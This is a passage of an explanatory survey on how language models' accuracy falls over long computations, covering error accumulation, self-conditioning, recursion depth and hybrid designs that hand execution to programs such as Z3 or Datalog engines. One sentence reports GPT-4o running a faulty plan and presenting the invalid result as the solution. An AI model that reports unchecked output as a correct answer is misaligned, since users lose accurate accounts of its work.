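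In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) examined execution errors more closely. They put the best strategy for each puzzle in the prompt and asked for one move at a time, along with the resulting position. This let them distinguish choosing the wrong move from choosing the right one but writing down the wrong position. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's mistakes were mostly wrong moves. Its error rate was at most 8% at any step with up to 12 disks, which is low for one move but makes an error-free solution of thousands of moves very unlikely.

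On Checker Jumping, most mistakes were of the second kind, concentrated at a few steps. With 12 or more checkers per side, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time at some steps, typically because it dropped a red checker when copying a long row. GPT-5.2 passed that threshold at 15 checkers per side, and its typical mistake was adding an extra blue checker. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might have done better with more effort. But these were copying errors, made even though the model had the right strategy and only one move to make.

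In River Crossing with four or five pairs, unlike in Tower of Hanoi, the hard part is finding a solution at all. A breadth-first search both finds a solution and executes it, so the model only has to describe the rules correctly and recognise that a search will work.

The episode therefore supports using a program for long executions, but it does not show that the program will be right. Khan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the 20-pair puzzle and access to Python. It wrote a plausible but faulty plan, ran it and presented the invalid result as the solution. o4-mini also started with a faulty plan, but it simulated the crossings, found the error and switched to a method that kept couples together.

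## Why do errors grow as a computation gets longer?

A model that gets almost every step right can still fail at most long tasks, simply because they have so many steps. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability *e*, whatever happened before, and never repairs one. The chance that all *n* steps are right is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of 0.1% per move, the model completes all 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error about 36% of the time. That falls to 13% with eleven disks and under 2% with twelve.

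Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula to work out how long a task a model can manage. If its accuracy per step is *p*, its success rate falls to *s* after

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

steps. For a success rate of one half, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
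| 99.99% | 6,931 |

When a model's error rate per step falls to a tenth, it can finish tasks about ten times as long. Improving from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, so progress can seem to stall on such tests while the length of task a model can finish is still growing fast.

### Where the independent-error model fails

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that one mistake doesn't affect the chance of another, and that the model never recovers. Real runs break all of these assumptions to some extent.

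In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b work through MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code in 64 rounds. In the basic version, conventional programs did the arithmetic, while the model had to make 196 calls to them in the right order and pass four numbers from round to round. In seven of the longer runs, it skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, a pattern that independent errors would almost never produce.

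Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 produced the right one. Another 71 runs produced none, and nearly half of those stopped within the first 24 calls. Some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers ended early, so neither 21 out of 34 nor 21 out of 105 is a fair estimate of the success rate.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that recovering from errors can raise the success rate above the formula's prediction, but recovery seems to be rare in plain calculation. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on step-by-step arithmetic. Accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower on 95-step procedures than on 5-step ones, and models hardly ever corrected a wrong answer later in the same reply.

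It is harder to tell whether the error rate changes during a task, because success falls with length even if the rate is constant. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant rate fitted the results of AI agents on a set of research and engineering tasks. At a constant rate, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve and found that every model's failure rate fell as the task went on. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

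But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of steps in half of its tasks and at 1% of steps in the other half. At the first step, the average failure rate is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have already failed, so the average rate among the remaining tasks is about 2.2%, although no task has become easier. To see what happens within a task, researchers have to score individual steps or at least make the tasks alike.

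### Small errors that add up to a wrong token

In *A model of errors in transformers* (January 2026, also at ICML), Raju and Netrapalli kept the task fixed and varied its length. They found that accuracy usually stayed near 100% up to a certain length and then dropped quickly. If errors were independent, accuracy would instead fall steadily from the start.

One explanation is that small errors accumulate in attention, the part of the network that sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model computes the next one. To add two long numbers, a model needs only two digits and a carry at each step, and every other token should get a weight of zero. If the weights are slightly off, each irrelevant token adds a small error, and a longer text contains more of these tokens. The network then outputs the token closest to its result. This removes small errors, as rounding 6.9 to 7 does,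 but once the total error passes a threshold, the closest token is the wrong one.

How fast the total grows depends on whether the small errors point the same way. A hundred equal errors in random directions typically add up to about ten times one error, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times. Raju and Netrapalli assume the second case, because the same faulty weights operate throughout the reply and the same few digits keep recurring. The typical size of the largest error is then proportional to the length *c* of the task. They also assume that this error follows a normal distribution in each of *q* directions. The accuracy *a* is the probability that the error stays below the threshold:

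*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here γ(*x*, *y*) is the integral of *t*^(*x* − 1) e^(−*t*) from 0 to *y*, and Γ(*x*) is the same integral from 0 to infinity, so *a* lies between 0 and 1. The noise rate *r* measures the error that each token adds relative to the threshold, and *q* is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Both *r* and *q* depend on the model and the prompt.

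For *q* = 2 the formula simplifies to

*a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

The table gives its values for *r* = 0.0001, next to an independent-error curve with the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Between 50 and 200 steps, accuracy falls from 98% to 22% although the noise per token stays the same. A sudden collapse like the one in the Apple puzzles can therefore happen without a sudden loss of ability. At extreme lengths, accuracy becomes higher with accumulating errors than with independent ones, because each doubling of the length divides accuracy by four when errors accumulate and squares it when they are independent.

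### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The eight tasks were:

- reversing a list
- applying a chain of formulas of the form *ax* + *b*
- choosing the numbers in a list that give the largest sum without taking two neighbours
- listing the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels
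- adding decimal numbers
- adding decimal numbers by a prescribed method
- adding binary numbers
- multiplying by 7,869

The formula fitted nearly all the results well. For the Tower of Hanoi, the fitted values imply that accuracy falls to 50% at about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Gemini Flash and 130 for Gemini Pro.

The curve did not fit Gemini Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, as accuracy rose and fell erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. They wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, pair them up and carry. With this prompt, Gemini Pro's results followed the curve.

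A good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism, because the formula has two adjustable parameters for each model and task, and nobody measured the attention errors themselves. The formula also fits about equally well if the errors point in random directions, in which case *rc* replaces *rc*². Raju and Netrapalli prefer *rc*² because it gives values of *q* that are easier to interpret, but even those values vary a lot. For the chain of formulas, where every answer is a whole number from −9 to 9, *q* is 13.9 for Gemini Flash and 1.0 for Gemini Pro. It isn't obvious why Flash should have fourteen times as many plausible wrong answers as Pro on the same task.

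One experiment tests the mechanism more directly. If errors come from attention to the wrong digits, labelling each digit should reduce them. Raju and Netrapalli prompted Gemini Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 34 becomes 3*x* + 4, and to multiply the polynomials. This labels each digit with its place. Flash did better with this prompt than the stronger Gemini Pro did with the ordinary one. However, the prompt also changed the method of multiplication, so the labels may not be the only reason Flash did better.

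### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues studied individual steps by giving each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number, such as 88 for "alarm" and −31 for "coach". In each turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so it measured execution alone.

The main models were Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they had to answer without reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

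The models were nearly perfect at looking up a number or adding two numbers when they didn't have to keep a running total. When they were given the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. So the difficulty was mostly in keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The scoring counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop means the model was making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

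Accuracy could have declined because the text was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100 each time so that the length stayed the same. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still somewhat less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more wrong answers, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

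Larger models were less sensitive to length but no less sensitive to earlier mistakes. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors to that history. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a series of wrong sums may make another one more likely.

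Related effects appear in agents, which are models that act through software tools. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models often repeated a tool call that had just failed. Rewording the error message made almost no difference, but replacing the text of the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong stopped the exact repeats in every model. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed published records of failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker, because in a realistic task it is often unclear which steps were wrong.

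A wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time, without reasoning. The model had to number the records and report any code it had seen before. When Serval raised one number in the history by ten, the model kept correctly adding one to the wrong number in all 20 runs, so every later number was wrong. When a program supplied the correct count before each record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

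Left alone, the same model never miscounted in 8,000 steps, but its rate of first errors in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. Part of the reason is that late in the ledger the model has more codes to track, and some repeats refer to records 150 or 300 steps back. Repeats from 5 or 40 steps back caused no more trouble late in the ledger than early. An error rate can therefore rise because the steps get harder, even if the model hasn't become worse at executing them.

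### What reasoning changes

Reasoning removed the self-conditioning in the running-total test. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right rather than to produce the most likely continuation of the text. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led the model to work out each turn independently.

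Gemma 3 models asked for a chain of thought still did worse after a history with more errors. Telling models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the available text length and sometimes contained mistakes. Deleting all but the latest turns helped, but this works only if those turns contain everything the model needs, as they do with a running total.

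In Pai and Xian's test, by contrast, gpt-oss-120b's success rate collapsed when the software deleted the earlier reasoning. This may be because a running total is a single number contained in the last answer, while MD5 also requires the model to keep track of which round it is in and where each of the four numbers goes next. But missing information can't be the whole reason, because the model also failed when the researchers kept that reasoning but moved it into the visible replies. Those runs usually went wrong within the first 12 to 24 of the 196 calls.

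Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the error rate that would produce each result if errors were independent.

| Model (2025) | Steps in one reply | Implied error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
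| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the implied accuracy per step differs by less than 0.2 percentage points. Without reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six steps. A model can add a list of numbers in any order, so this test is easier than one in which each step needs the previous result. Reasoning also made a large difference in a test of matrix multiplication, where the order matters.

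All of these models are more than a year old, but their successors still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026), models wrote code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. Claude Fable 5.1, running in the coding tool Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra both scored about a fifth as much on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. Later stages depend on earlier ones, so this decline may reflect harder problems as well as accumulated mistakes.

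### Pattern matching as a rival explanation

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Faith and Fate* that language models handle long calculations by recognising pieces that resemble examples from their training and stringing them together, rather than by carrying out the whole procedure. This would work for short problems, which contain mostly familiar pieces, and fail for long ones.

"Faith and Fate" tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. After further training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was nearly perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but did badly on larger ones. Training it on solutions with every intermediate step written out didn't help with larger problems.

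To look for signs of pattern matching, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph, with a node for every intermediate result, and checked how often parts of the graph occurred in the training data. Parts from problems the model got right occurred there much more often than parts from problems it got wrong. When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one correctly, its working still contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time. A person who makes a mistake in the working will usually get the wrong product. The model may have produced some of the products, or parts of them, from memory without needing the steps.

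Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since they couldn't see which tokens the models were using. They offer a second explanation, which is much closer to the independent-error model. If a procedure repeatedly applies the same imperfect step, mistakes build up, and only luck can bring the calculation back to the right value. With a 1% chance of a new mistake and a 0.1% chance of a lucky recovery at each step, long-run success can't exceed about 9%. This argument applies to anything that executes steps imperfectly, so it isn't evidence for pattern matching in particular.

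### Which evidence separates the explanations

Both accounts predict that accuracy falls with length, so observing another such decline doesn't help us choose between them. The best evidence for accumulating errors comes from the experiment with altered histories. The model had to do the same kind of lookup and addition at the same turn each time, and only the number of earlier mistakes changed, so a lack of similar training examples can't explain why its accuracy fell. Self-conditioning is arguably a kind of pattern matching too, but the pattern is in the conversation rather than the training data.

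Raju and Netrapalli's tests are evidence against a simpler version of the rival view, that the models don't know the procedure. They included pseudocode in the prompt for a task from *Faith and Fate*, choosing non-adjacent numbers, and accuracy still fell with length. GPT-5's 2,176 steps are also hard to reconcile with Dziri and colleagues' suggestion that models of this kind may be inherently unable to solve long compositional tasks.

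Other results favour pattern matching. Correct products with faulty working are hard to explain as noise, because a random mistake in the working should usually spoil the answer. Gemini Pro's results on ordinary addition were erratic, but they followed a smooth curve when the prompt prescribed a method. This suggests that even a reasoning model from 2025 doesn't always use one general procedure without such a prompt.

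Familiarity may also matter in the Tower of Hanoi. Raju and Netrapalli fitted a curve to DeepSeek-R1's results with shuffled disk labels, and it implies a success rate of about 0.2% at 255 moves. With the usual labels, Shojaee and colleagues measured 18.2% for R1 on the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and shuffled labels add a lookup to every move, but one would expect a gap this large if R1 had partly learned the familiar sequence. A proper test would give the same model both versions at several lengths, with the same instructions.

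Accumulating errors are the better-supported explanation for reasoning models on simple, repeated steps. Pattern matching has stronger support for the older models that Dziri and colleagues tested, and it probably still affects which method a newer model uses. In a hybrid design, having a program execute the steps keeps errors from accumulating, but if the model has picked a familiar procedure that doesn't fit the problem, the program will still carry it out.

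## Is recursion harder for models than length alone would explain?

Recursive tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi are usually long as well, so it is hard to separate the effect of recursion from the effect of length. Recursion also requires a solver to keep track of unfinished work, and the amount can grow without limit. When a model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps, recursion depth seems to hurt its performance more than length does. There is much less evidence about models that reason in text. Current models are also worse at writing recursive programs than other programs, which matters for hybrid designs.

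### What a stack adds

These two expressions contain the same five numbers and four operations each:

- 2 + 3 + 4 − 5 − 2
- 2 × (3 + (4 − (5 − 2)))

A reader can work through the first expression from left to right, keeping only a running total (5, 9, 4, 2). In the second, the reader can't calculate anything until the innermost bracket, with three operations still to be done by then.

| Text just read | Calculation | Still waiting |
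| --- | --- | --- |
| `2 × (` | – | 2 × |
| `3 + (` | – | 2 ×, 3 + |
| `4 − (` | – | 2 ×, 3 +, 4 − |
| `5 − 2)` | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 ×, 3 +, 4 − |
| `)` | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 ×, 3 + |
| `)` | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 × |
| end | 2 × 4 = 8 | – |

The last column shows a stack. A flat sum of a thousand terms needs only one running total, while a thousand nested operations need a stack of almost a thousand entries.

Matched brackets, as in `([()])`, make the same demand without any arithmetic, because each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can recognise such strings if the nesting has a fixed maximum depth. Another textbook example, *aⁿbⁿ* (some number of a's followed by the same number of b's), is easier because a single counter is enough, so a model that gets it wrong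 may just have miscounted.

### What a model can compute in one pass

The argument by Banerjee and colleagues about the map of one-way streets rested on a limit for a single pass through the network. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) gave the original proof. It covers transformers that have a fixed number of layers *d* and store each internal number in a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. A threshold circuit can imitate any such transformer with a depth of

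3 + (9 + 2*d*⊕)*d*

where *d*⊕ is the fixed depth of a circuit that adds up a list of numbers. The length *n* does not appear in the formula, which places the transformer in the class TC⁰.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) applied the limit to nested arithmetic. The proof starts from Boolean formulas such as "true and not (false or true)". Evaluating them is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ circuits could evaluate every Boolean formula, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal.

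Boolean formulas translate into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x* and "*x* and *y*" becomes *x* × *y*, and these two are enough to express "or". A transformer that could evaluate every arithmetic expression could therefore evaluate every Boolean formula. So unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, which most complexity theorists doubt, a transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail on some sufficiently long expressions, even if its width grows polynomially with the expression's length.

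The theorem doesn't give the expression length at which its limit applies. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) shows that for one family of tree-shaped questions, the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the question's size. The base-2 logarithm of a thousand is about ten, and large models have dozens of layers. The limit therefore can't explain why a particular model fails at seven levels of brackets.

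The limit also applies to some tasks that don't need a stack. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves the same result for some finite-state machines. One example is a shell game in which someone repeatedly swaps two of five cups. The cups have only 120 possible arrangements and no step has to be set aside and finished later, but each swap acts on the result of the one before. A single pass can't handle a long series of dependent steps, and deep nesting is one way to create such a series.

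Written steps remove the limit in principle. *Do Efficient Transformers Really Save Computation?* (2024) describes the method. At each step, the model finds two neighbouring numbers joined by an operation that is ready to carry out, replaces them with the result and copies everything else:

2 × (3 + (4 − (5 − 2))) = 2 × (3 + (4 − 3)) = 2 × (3 + 1) = 2 × 4 = 8

The text now holds the stack, and no single step requires looking more than one level deep, but the model has to do a lot of copying. A hundred operations nested like this take about 400 symbols to write down and about 20,000 to work out, and a copying error at any step can spoil the answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proposes a model that calls itself on each sub-expression, which can avoid much of this copying.

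### How much the written steps matter in practice

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns the theoretical argument into a measure for real networks. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. The paper calculates upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, but these don't show how much of that depth a trained model uses.

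In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* measured this directly by making models answer at once. It used questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model has to work out that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, without writing down the 86. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions correctly and 34% of three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse. The questions use facts the models are expected to know and are only a line long, so length does not explain the errors.

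*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested longer chains on eleven open-weight models. The prompt listed short Python functions that call one another, and the model had to give the value of the outermost one. When one model call had to cover the whole chain, accuracy was 88% to 100% for one level, at most 52% for four and at most 15% for eight. Independent errors at each level would produce a smaller drop, since a model that got each level right 88% of the time would still get 36% of eight-level chains right.

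When each call covered only one level and passed its result on, eight of the models scored between 43% and 99% on eight-level chains. Those scores are roughly what we would expect if errors were independent and accuracy was 90% to 99.9% per level. The other three models, all versions of OLMo 2, stayed at 4% to 6%, so splitting the chain doesn't help every model.

These tests show how much intermediate results matter, but each extra level also adds an operation. *CombEval* (2026) has the same limitation. Accuracy on its counting problems fell as nesting increased from one level to four, even for GPT-5.5 and other recent models, but the number of operations increased too.

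### Varying depth and length separately

*Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023) and its successor, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), trained small transformers on examples of two recursive functions, tree traversal and adding one to a binary number. To add one, you change a final 0 to 1. If the last digit is 1, you change it to 0 and add one to the rest, so 10111 becomes 11000 after three recursive steps. Only one in 32 random numbers ends in five or more ones, so a model can do well on most examples without learning the general rule. According to a later summary in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025), the trained models often used shortcuts that failed on edge cases.

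He then compared depth and length directly by training a small GPT-2 model on Boolean formulas with at most five operations. The model had to answer true or false without writing out any steps, and guessing would score 50%. Among formulas with ten operations, accuracy was 80% at depth 4, 62% at depth 5, 54% at depth 6 and 51% at depth 7. Accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth and −0.21 with length.

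The second figure understates the effect of length. At depth 4, accuracy fell from 100% with five operations to 70% with seven and then levelled off, and a correlation measures such a pattern poorly. In He's experiment, depth is the length of the longest series of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, rather than the size of the stack. A formula evaluated from left to right can therefore count as deep even if only one or two values are waiting at any time. This makes the experiment better evidence about how models handle dependent steps than about how they keep track of unfinished work.

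He concludes that the model fails because its number of layers is fixed. But models with four and eight layers had almost the same accuracy at every depth. If layers were the limit, the larger model should have handled greater depths. The training examples may matter more. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) trained a small classifier, which is not a language model, to recognise well-formed expressions of up to 12 symbols. It still classified mostly flat expressions of 1,000 symbols perfectly, but it failed on purely nested ones at depth 2. When expressions of depth 2 to 4 made up about 30% of the training data, the same design handled depth 10 but became worse at long expressions.

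Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, came closest to separating the effect of nesting depth from that of length. They trained a small transformer on nested parentheses and then gave it unusually long strings, some of which stayed shallow while others opened one bracket after another. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in every case. The model's error stayed low on the shallow strings and grew with depth on the others. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the same network could represent the right rule, but that training fails to find it.

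They also tested a commercial model on arithmetic. GPT-5.1 Instant, which answers without long reasoning, solved all five long flat expressions but only two of the five nested seven levels deep, even though the flat ones had more terms. With only ten expressions, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six. GPT-5.1 Thinking solved all ten, taking three to four minutes each. It may have used a calculator or a program, so the result doesn't show how well it handles depth in its own text.

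### Carrying out the steps of a machine

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, April 2026) presents ChomskyBench, which tests execution with larger models. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. In one task, the model receives the rules of a machine that recognises palindromes, runs it on "abba" and reports the number of steps, the final state and how many marks of each kind the machine made. The answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

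The table covers all 115 tasks and twelve models, mostly from 2025. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Task type | Memory the machine needs | Average accuracy | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | A fixed number of states | 22% | 42% |
| Deterministic context-free | A stack | 13% | 21% |
| Non-deterministic context-free | A stack, with a choice of moves | 16% | 29% |
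| Context-sensitive | A tape limited by the input's length | 10% | 25% |
| Recursively enumerable | An unlimited tape | 11% | 22% |

Ten of the twelve models did worse on the deterministic stack tasks than on the regular ones, as expected if stacks add difficulty. But Dong and colleagues overstate the decline across the hierarchy when they call it strict. OpenAI's o3, the best model overall, scored 20.7% on the deterministic stack tasks and 25.0% on the context-sensitive ones, which are supposed to be harder. Even the best model failed more than half of the regular tasks, which need no stack.

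Harder languages often need longer strings, so Dong and colleagues used strings of overlapping lengths at each level. They report that accuracy fell more steeply from one level to the next than it did as strings got longer within a level. This is some evidence that length doesn't fully explain the drop, although the tasks also differ in their number of rules and in their questions.

To find out why models failed, the team asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to grade wrong answers from seven models on a scale of 1 to 5. Scores ranged from 3.65 to 4.38 for interpreting the machine's states and conditions, and from 2.96 to 3.98 for applying its rules. All seven models scored lower on applying the rules, which fits the pattern in the Tower of Hanoi. These grades may be unreliable, because DeepSeek-V3.1 got only 12.5% of the benchmark right and some of the answers it graded were its own.

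Dong and colleagues also describe failures on *aⁿbⁿ* as a loss of the implicit stack, but a counting error would look the same. Switching on DeepSeek's reasoning mode raised its accuracy on regular tasks from 5.8% to 20.8% but made no clear difference on the stack tasks. So although writing out the steps removes the limit in theory, a model can still make mistakes in carrying them out. Conventional programs solved every task in under a millisecond.

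There is good evidence that, when models answer immediately, deep or dependent computations are harder than flat ones of the same length. When models write out their reasoning, needing to keep a stack probably adds some difficulty, but nobody has yet cleanly separated this effect from accumulated copying and tracking errors in a leading model.

### Writing a recursive program

A hybrid design can leave the stack to a program, but the model still has to describe the recursion correctly. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DATALOGBENCH*, tested this with Datalog, a language in which a program is a set of logical rules. For example, these two rules define which places someone can reach on a map of one-way streets:

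```
can_drive(A, B) :- street(A, B).
can_drive(A, C) :- street(A, B), can_drive(B, C).
```

The first rule is the base case, a direct street from A to B. The second takes one street and then uses `can_drive` again. The Datalog engine applies the rules until they produce no new facts, so the model doesn't have to carry out the recursion.

The benchmark has 136 tasks, 78 of which have a recursive reference solution. Each model received a question in English and the names and types of the relations, and had to write a program that gave exactly the right output on inputs the model had not seen. The six models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved between 23.5% and 51.3% of the recursive tasks and between 67.8% and 85.1% of the others.

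Length does not explain much of this gap. Half of the reference programs have three rules or fewer. When Li and colleagues compared tasks of similar complexity, judged by features such as the number of conditions per rule, the number of input relations and the length of the question, the gap across all models and prompts shrank from 35.6 points to 27.8 (95% interval 17 to 39). Accounting for the number of rules as well barely changed the gap.

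A more serious complication is that many solutions need a helper relation, which the question doesn't mention and the model has to invent and declare. Of the 59 tasks whose reference solution has a helper, 47 are also recursive. The models solved 17.7% to 48.9% of the tasks with both features and 73.9% to 89.1% of those with neither. The 27.8-point estimate already compares tasks that match on whether they have a helper, so recursion seems to add difficulty of its own. Li and colleagues caution that the tasks also differ in other ways, so they don't treat recursion as a proven cause.

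Helpers and recursion also lead to different errors. Helpers mostly cause compile errors, often because the model forgot a declaration. Recursive tasks without helpers are the only group in which more programs ran and gave wrong output (25.8%) than failed to compile (17.4%). The models usually recognised that a task called for recursion, but got the base case, the recursive step or the link between the variables wrong.

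One of Claude Opus 5's mistakes, on a task about pairs in the same generation of a hierarchy, shows how this happens. The reference program puts the recursive call between a step up and a step down, so every step up has a matching step down, as in *aⁿbⁿ*. Claude put the recursive call first and added an up-down or down-up pair after it, which produces a chain with no nesting. It also assumed that the relation works in both directions. Claude's program ran and found 3,203 of the 3,210 correct pairs, along with 3,200 wrong ones.

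Lawsen's models had no such trouble with the Tower of Hanoi, whose recursive program appears in many textbooks. Familiarity probably helps with the Datalog tasks too, since many of them also come from public sources. But Li and colleagues renamed the relations, and they could not measure how much the models remembered.

Li and colleagues also ran two coding agents that could compile their programs and see where the output was wrong on one example. This feedback raised the share of recursive tasks solved from 37.2% to 75.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 50.9% to 79.9% for Claude Opus 5. Compile errors almost disappeared. Most of the remaining programs that ran but gave wrong results were for recursive tasks, about 19 of 23 per run for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 of 17 for Claude.

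In each run, about 130 of an agent's programs gave the right output on the example, but 15 to 17 of those failed on new inputs. A hybrid design can't catch these translation errors just by running the program, because the engine correctly executes a recursion that the user didn't ask for.

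## How do hybrid designs divide the work, and what are the arguments for them?

Hybrid designs divide a task between a model and a program in several ways. The model can write Datalog rules for an engine to run, propose answers for a program to check, or guide a search that a program carries out. In the newest designs, the model decides when to write and run code. A small scheduling problem shows how these designs differ and which mistakes go undetected in each.

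### The scheduling problem

Ana, Ben and Chloe need a one-hour video call on Tuesday, starting on the hour. The request to the model reads:

> Ana is busy until noon. Chloe has to leave at 3. Ben is in London, an hour behind the other two in Paris, and teaches from 12 to 2 his time.

The only unknown is the hour at which the call starts, here in Paris time. Each sentence puts a condition on it:

- Ana: *start* ≥ 12
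- Chloe: *start* + 1 ≤ 15, because the call has to end by 15:00
- Ben: *start* + 1 ≤ 13 or *start* ≥ 15, because his class runs from 13:00 to 15:00 in Paris

Ana and Chloe's conditions leave 12, 13 and 14 as possible start hours, and Ben's condition rules out 13 and 14, so the call starts at noon in Paris, which is 11:00 in London. A recent model should be able to work this out in its own text, but it might fail on a timetable for fifty people, where the same method still applies.

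### Translate, then solve

In this design, which papers call LLM-as-formalizer, the model translates the problem into a formal description and a program computes the answer. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, split the work into parsing, planning and execution. Parsing turns the English into a formal description, planning works out which steps lead to the answer, and execution carries them out. A model that answers with a chain of thought does all three. In SatLM it does only the parsing, and the solver Z3 does the rest. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For the video call, the model might write:

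```
from z3 import *
start = Int("start")                       # Paris time
s = Solver()
s.add(start >= 12)                         # Ana is busy until noon
s.add(start + 1 <= 15)                     # Chloe has to leave at 3
s.add(Or(start + 1 <= 13, start >= 15))    # Ben teaches 12 to 2, London time
print(s.check(), s.model())
```

Z3 returns `start = 12`. If the program then adds the condition that `start` is not 12 and runs Z3 again, Z3 finds no solution, so noon is the only answer.

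Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had left the planning to the model as well. Their model writes an ordinary Python program, and an interpreter runs it:

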